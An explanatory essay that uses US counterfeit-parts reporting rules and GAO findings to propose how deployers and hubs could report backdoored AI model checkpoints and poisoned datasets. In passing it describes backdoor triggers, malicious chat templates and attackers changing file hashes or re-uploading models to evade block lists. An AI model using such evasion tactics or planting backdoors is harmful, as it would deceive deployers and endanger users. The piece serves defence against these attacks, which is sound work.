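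Publishing other identifiers alongside the file hash makes evasion harder. An attacker can change the file hash by editing the metadata, but a separate hash of each block of weights would still match. The chat template should have its own hash, since the same malicious template can appear in many models. For a dataset, the affected web addresses and any distinctive phrases are useful identifiers.

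The hashes of a suspect artifact are safe to publish immediately. A backdoor's trigger is more sensitive because anyone who reads it can activate the backdoor in models that are still running, but other users need it to test their own copies. The deployer can give the trigger to the hub and the model's maker first, then publish it once people have had time to remove the model.

### Why buyers keep suspect parts

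US federal purchasing rules normally let a contractor correct or replace goods that fail inspection, but they treat counterfeits differently. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten quality-assurance text that agencies now use, the government's contracting officer must give instructions for handling a suspect part. Agency policy may require the officer to have the contractor keep it as evidence. A seller who gets a fake back can sell it to somebody else, and the buyer loses the best proof of what happened.

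The first reason doesn't apply to a file, because the uploader still has the original. The second applies even more strongly, because an uploader can delete or replace a repository within minutes and a hub may remove it after a complaint. The deployer's copy may then be the only one that investigators can get. Deleting a suspect model destroys that evidence and leaves everyone else's copies in place.

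The hash block takes a suspect file out of circulation, as locking up a suspect chip does for hardware. The stored copy serves only as evidence. The deployer should share it privately with the hub, the maker or investigators. Uploading it again to demonstrate the problem would give others another place to download it.

### From shared test results to a legal duty

The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP) began in 1959 to let the US armed services share test results on missile parts, so that contractors didn't all repeat the same tests. It later became the government's central database for reports of defective products. Participants say it has saved them more than $2.1 billion, according to *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2019), the Federal Register notice of a new reporting rule. The notice's examples include counterfeit electronic parts that would have caused a $100 million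 satellite to fail in orbit.

For most of this time, reporting was largely voluntary, and many people didn't report. Senate investigators found about 1,800 cases of suspect counterfeit parts from 2009 and 2010. GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) recounts that the vast majority appeared to have gone unreported to the Department of Defense or criminal authorities.

Congress responded with Section 818 of the defence authorization act for 2012. It requires defence contractors and subcontractors to report counterfeit and suspect counterfeit electronic parts to GIDEP within 60 days. It also protects them from civil liability for a report if they made a reasonable effort to check the part.

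The act also gave contractors a financial reason to report. They normally can't charge the government for replacing counterfeit parts. The department's rules allowed an exception only if the contractor had an approved detection system, the government had supplied the parts, and the contractor had given notice within 60 days.

### The 2019 rule

In 2014, federal agencies proposed extending the duty to every agency and all kinds of supplies, including parts that were seriously defective but not fake. Companies objected to the cost. The final rule, which took effect in December 2019, was much narrower:

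| | 2014 proposal | 2019 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reports and other responses | 474,000 | 5,166 |
| Expected hours of work | 1,422,000 | 30,986 |

The rule covers critical items, items that must meet higher quality standards, and electronic parts in larger defence purchases. It exempts contracts for commercial products, foreign companies with no office or paying agent in the United States, and items under criminal investigation unless the investigators approve the report. It also implements the liability protection in Section 818. The rule was still a significant expansion, according to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, because the earlier duty covered only electronic parts under defence contracts.

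The commercial exemption is odd, given the reasons for the rule. The Federal Register notice lists rivets, bolts, connectors and other faulty or fake goods that GIDEP reports helped to remove, and describes them as largely common commercial parts that can enter any supply chain. A contractor that buys such a part for a covered product must still report it, but the part's supplier, who may know who else bought it, often has no duty to report.

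Several of the rule's details would suit AI reporting:

- The 60 days start when a contractor first has reason to suspect a part, since most parts are still only suspect at the time of the first report.
- The duty falls on whoever discovers the problem. Some companies wanted it to fall only on whoever delivered the part.
- An offer from an unauthorized seller isn't enough without credible evidence against the part itself.
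- Reports are permanent, but their authors can add corrections, which readers see beside the original.

*FAR Overhaul*, this year's rewrite of federal purchasing rules, keeps both the clause requiring reporting and the commercial exemption. The Department of War still requires many of its contractors to have procedures for quarantining and reporting suspect parts and for checking GIDEP reports from others.

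The rewritten text is still temporary. Agencies are using it under interim instructions while the government turns the whole rewrite into permanent regulations, which the White House budget office is publishing in three batches (OMB, 2026). By late September, agencies had proposed eight of the 12 planned rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. The first two batches did not include the quality-assurance part.

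One of the proposed rules could eventually weaken the reporting duty. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* reports that any requirement not based in statute would expire after four years unless the government renewed it. An expired requirement would stay in force until a further rulemaking removed it, according to Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). Section 818 protects the duty to report electronic parts bought for defence, but the broader duties added in 2019 have no such protection and could lapse.

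### What GAO found in 2016

GAO examined how well compulsory reporting of suspect counterfeits was working for defence. It counted 526 reports in GIDEP for fiscal years 2011 to 2015. Contractors submitted more than 90 percent of them. Most dated from 2011 and 2012, so reporting fell around the time it became compulsory.

Officials and contractors gave GAO several reasons for the fall:

- **An unusual peak.** Congressional attention in 2011 and 2012 led contractors to search their existing stock, where they found fakes that nobody had noticed before.
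- **An amnesty.** For a short time from late 2010, companies could report a part without naming its supplier. Most of the extra reports came from distributors that have reported little since.
- **Fewer fakes.** Contractors had become more careful about which independent distributors they used.

Good evidence also indicated that many suspect parts were never reported to GIDEP. Defence agencies had labelled 268 reports in a separate quality database as suspect counterfeits, but only ten were clearly documented as having gone to GIDEP. Some of the others were probably false alarms that were quickly cleared up, but officials agreed that at least some should have been reported. The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies about 90 percent of the military's repair parts, submitted nine reports in five years.

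This evidence shows that the total was too low, but it doesn't explain the fall, because agencies may have under-reported just as much in 2011. A count of reports can't show whether the number of fakes changed, the willingness to report them changed, or both did.

The count also depended heavily on five companies, which submitted 43 percent of the reports. Three were independent distributors, with 103 reports, and two were equipment manufacturers, with 122. If one of them had changed its reporting policy, the yearly figures could have shifted noticeably without any change in the number of fakes.

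Nobody at the department was checking whether agencies reported what they found. The agencies and contractors also disagreed about how much evidence they needed:

| Organisation | Evidence it wanted before reporting a suspect counterfeit | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| One contractor | Any indication that the part might be counterfeit | Almost none |
| Another contractor | Routine laboratory tests | Usually under 60 days |
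| A Navy engineering centre | A high enough score, with more points for more reliable tests | A week to a month |
| Defense Logistics Agency | A criminal investigation that confirmed the part was counterfeit | Up to five to seven years |

While it waited, the Defense Logistics Agency reported such parts only as nonconforming, in reports that companies couldn't read. Some officials feared that an early warning would alert the suspects. Defense criminal investigators told GAO that they seldom needed to delay a report for this reason, and that if a part endangered health or safety, warning people came first.

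Companies made 96 percent of all downloads of suspect counterfeit reports, but they could not read 29 of the 43 reports that government agencies submitted. The 2019 rule didn't solve this. According to the Federal Register notice, the department may need to withhold sensitive reports temporarily and is expected to release them "when deemed appropriate", which sets no deadline.

Some contractors hesitated to report because they feared that a supplier would sue them if a part turned out to be genuine, and contractors disagreed about whether the protection in Section 818 was enough. Almost half of the 526 reports didn't name the supplier. Contractors said such reports were hard to act on, because they often need the name to find the parts in their own stock.

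The private company ERAI received over 4,000 reports of suspect counterfeits in the same five years, more than seven times as many as GIDEP. ERAI and government officials said this was largely because people can report to ERAI anonymously. ERAI also covers commercial electronics, and GAO didn't check its data, so the ratio doesn't measure how many defence cases went unreported.

### Why a list of known fakes isn't enough

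ERAI's latest figures show that buyers can learn little from past reports. Of the 748 parts in its 2025 data, 81 percent had never appeared there before, according to Akhoundov, so a buyer who checked them against every earlier ERAI report would have recognised only about 141. One part in ten was from a brand that nobody had previously reported.

The original manufacturers are best placed to recognise a fake, but they made up only 4 percent of the organisations that reported parts.

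Yearly totals are also a poor guide to how common fakes are. ERAI's total fell by 29 percent in 2025, but the 2024 total included 248 parts that the US government had reported in one batch. Without that batch, it would have fallen by only 7 percent.

A list of known bad models would probably be even less useful for screening new downloads. Counterfeiters have to make or re-mark more chips, whereas an attacker can change one byte of a model file and upload it under a new name. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models returned within days of the takedown.

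Such a list is much better for finding models that are already in use. Every organisation that downloaded a file before it was exposed has a copy with the same hash, and the attacker can't change those copies. Deployers should therefore keep checking their approved models against new reports. GIDEP offers a similar service that compares a member's parts list with its database every day and sends an email if anything matches.

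### Where to report a model or dataset

AI has no equivalent of GIDEP. The main options in late 2026 were set up for other purposes, and few of them clearly accept a tampered model that an inspector caught before it did any harm:

| Channel | What it is for | Backdoored checkpoint | Poisoned dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Complaints about its own repositories | Yes | Yes |
| CVE, the public list of security flaws | Flaws in identifiable products | Perhaps, if somebody tampered with a genuine release | Unlikely |
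| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Attacks on AI systems | Yes, as part of an incident | Yes, as part of an incident |
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm from AI | Mainly after harm or a near miss | Mainly after harm or a near miss |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Failures of models, datasets and AI systems | Yes | Yes |

**Hubs** can act fastest because they control the downloads. But a takedown doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded or copies on other hubs, as with the malicious file that stayed on Ollama. It can also remove the public evidence. A hub could help people who look for the repository later by replacing it with a notice that lists the hashes and the reason for removal.

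**CVE** gives each flaw a number that security tools recognise. It works well for flaws in the software that loads models, such as the 2024 flaw that let chat templates run code. The backdoored 2024 releases of xz Utils, a widely used compression program, also have a CVE number, and a tampered release of a genuine model looks similar. A look-alike repository that was malicious from the start is harder to fit into CVE because there is no legitimate product with a flaw to fix.

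OpenSSF, the foundation behind the model-signing standard, maintains a public list dedicated to malicious software packages, in a format that programs can search. The same approach could work for models, since package URLs, a standard way for security tools to name software, can already identify a Hugging Face model and its exact commit.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI that includes poisoned data and tampered models. Since 2024 it has also collected reports of real incidents, which it anonymises to protect the victims and shares with a group of trusted contributors. The reports help researchers study trends, but they are less useful to a small company outside the group that needs to know today whether a particular file is safe.

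The AI Incident Database relies mostly on public accounts of harm, such as news stories. It has a separate category for harm that hasn't happened yet, but it isn't designed for looking up hashes. AVID is closer to what a deployer needs, because its reports can be about a particular model or dataset. But nobody has to report to it or check it before deploying a model.

Many industries also have an information-sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), where members warn one another about attacks. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one for AI. Such a centre would suit early, unconfirmed warnings, but if only members could read them, it would have the same problem as GIDEP's closed reports.

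The legal duties mostly apply to companies that make AI systems and other digital products, and mostly after something has gone wrong:

- The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting since September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. A company that sells a product containing a backdoored model might have to report it once somebody uses the backdoor.
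- The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to infrastructure.
- California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. These include unauthorized changes to a model's weights, but only if they lead to death or injury.

None of these laws requires a deployer to report a backdoored model that it found during inspection and never used. The US rule for counterfeit parts probably doesn't either. When a company asked whether the rule covered downloaded apps and program code, the agencies replied that the definition of a counterfeit item doesn't address embedded software or firmware. Many models would also count as commercial products, which the rule exempts.

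### Designing a reporting system for AI

Whoever discovers the problem should have to report it, as in the 2019 rule. Relying on developers to report would miss most cases if they report as rarely as chip manufacturers do. Requiring every user to report would be expensive and hard to enforce, so it makes sense to start with hubs, companies that sell AI products and organisations that use models for high-risk work. Exempting commercial products would defeat the purpose, because most organisations use models that anyone can get.

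**On what evidence.** Some contractors reported any suspicion, while the Defense Logistics Agency waited years for proof. A system for AI could avoid both extremes by setting a different response for each kind of finding:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Malicious code, or a file that fails the maker's signature check | Publish the identifiers at once |
| A trigger that reliably causes hidden behaviour | Publish the identifiers at once, and the trigger later |
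| A flag from one backdoor scanner | Tell the hub and the maker privately, and test again |
| An unknown uploader, with no other evidence | Don't report |

The third row needs care because nearly all flags are false alarms if backdoors are rare. Publishing every flag would then mostly accuse honest people, and readers would soon ignore the warnings.

Defence officials suggested to GAO a similar tiered system, in which early reports would be labelled preliminary. This would work better for AI than for chips, because anyone with the same file can repeat a test and confirm or correct the report, whereas a chip laboratory may have the only suspect part. The hub would have to keep a copy of what it removed and let qualified researchers examine it.

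Anyone should be able to search the identifiers of reported artifacts. If investigators need to withhold details, the restriction should have an end date. The system could hide the reporter's name, which seems to help ERAI get more reports, but it should name the account that supplied the artifact and, if known, the original source. In one Air Force case, the reports named only the distributor, so other buyers couldn't check whether they had parts from the same subcontractor through another seller.

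Anonymous reporting makes it easier to smear a competitor. Requiring each report to include the artifact's hash and a test that others can repeat would prevent much of this. Liability protection for reports made with reasonable care would give honest reporters less need to stay anonymous.

Electronics offers no good precedent for warning users of derived models, because one chip isn't made from another. A hub could follow the "base model" tags from a bad model to everything made from it and put a warning on each page. But the tags are often missing, and the losses compound with each generation. If 70 percent of derived models named their parent, the warning would reach 70 percent of the children, 49 percent of the grandchildren and 34 percent of the next generation.

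Hubs could find some of the related models that aren't listed as related by comparing weights. They already have the files, and a comparison may need only a small sample of each. Hubs should describe a match as a warning to test the model, since fine-tuning may have weakened or removed the backdoor. Many people download models without logging in, so a hub can't contact them all. Their software would have to check the list of reported hashes each time it loads a model, much as a web browser checks for dangerous sites.
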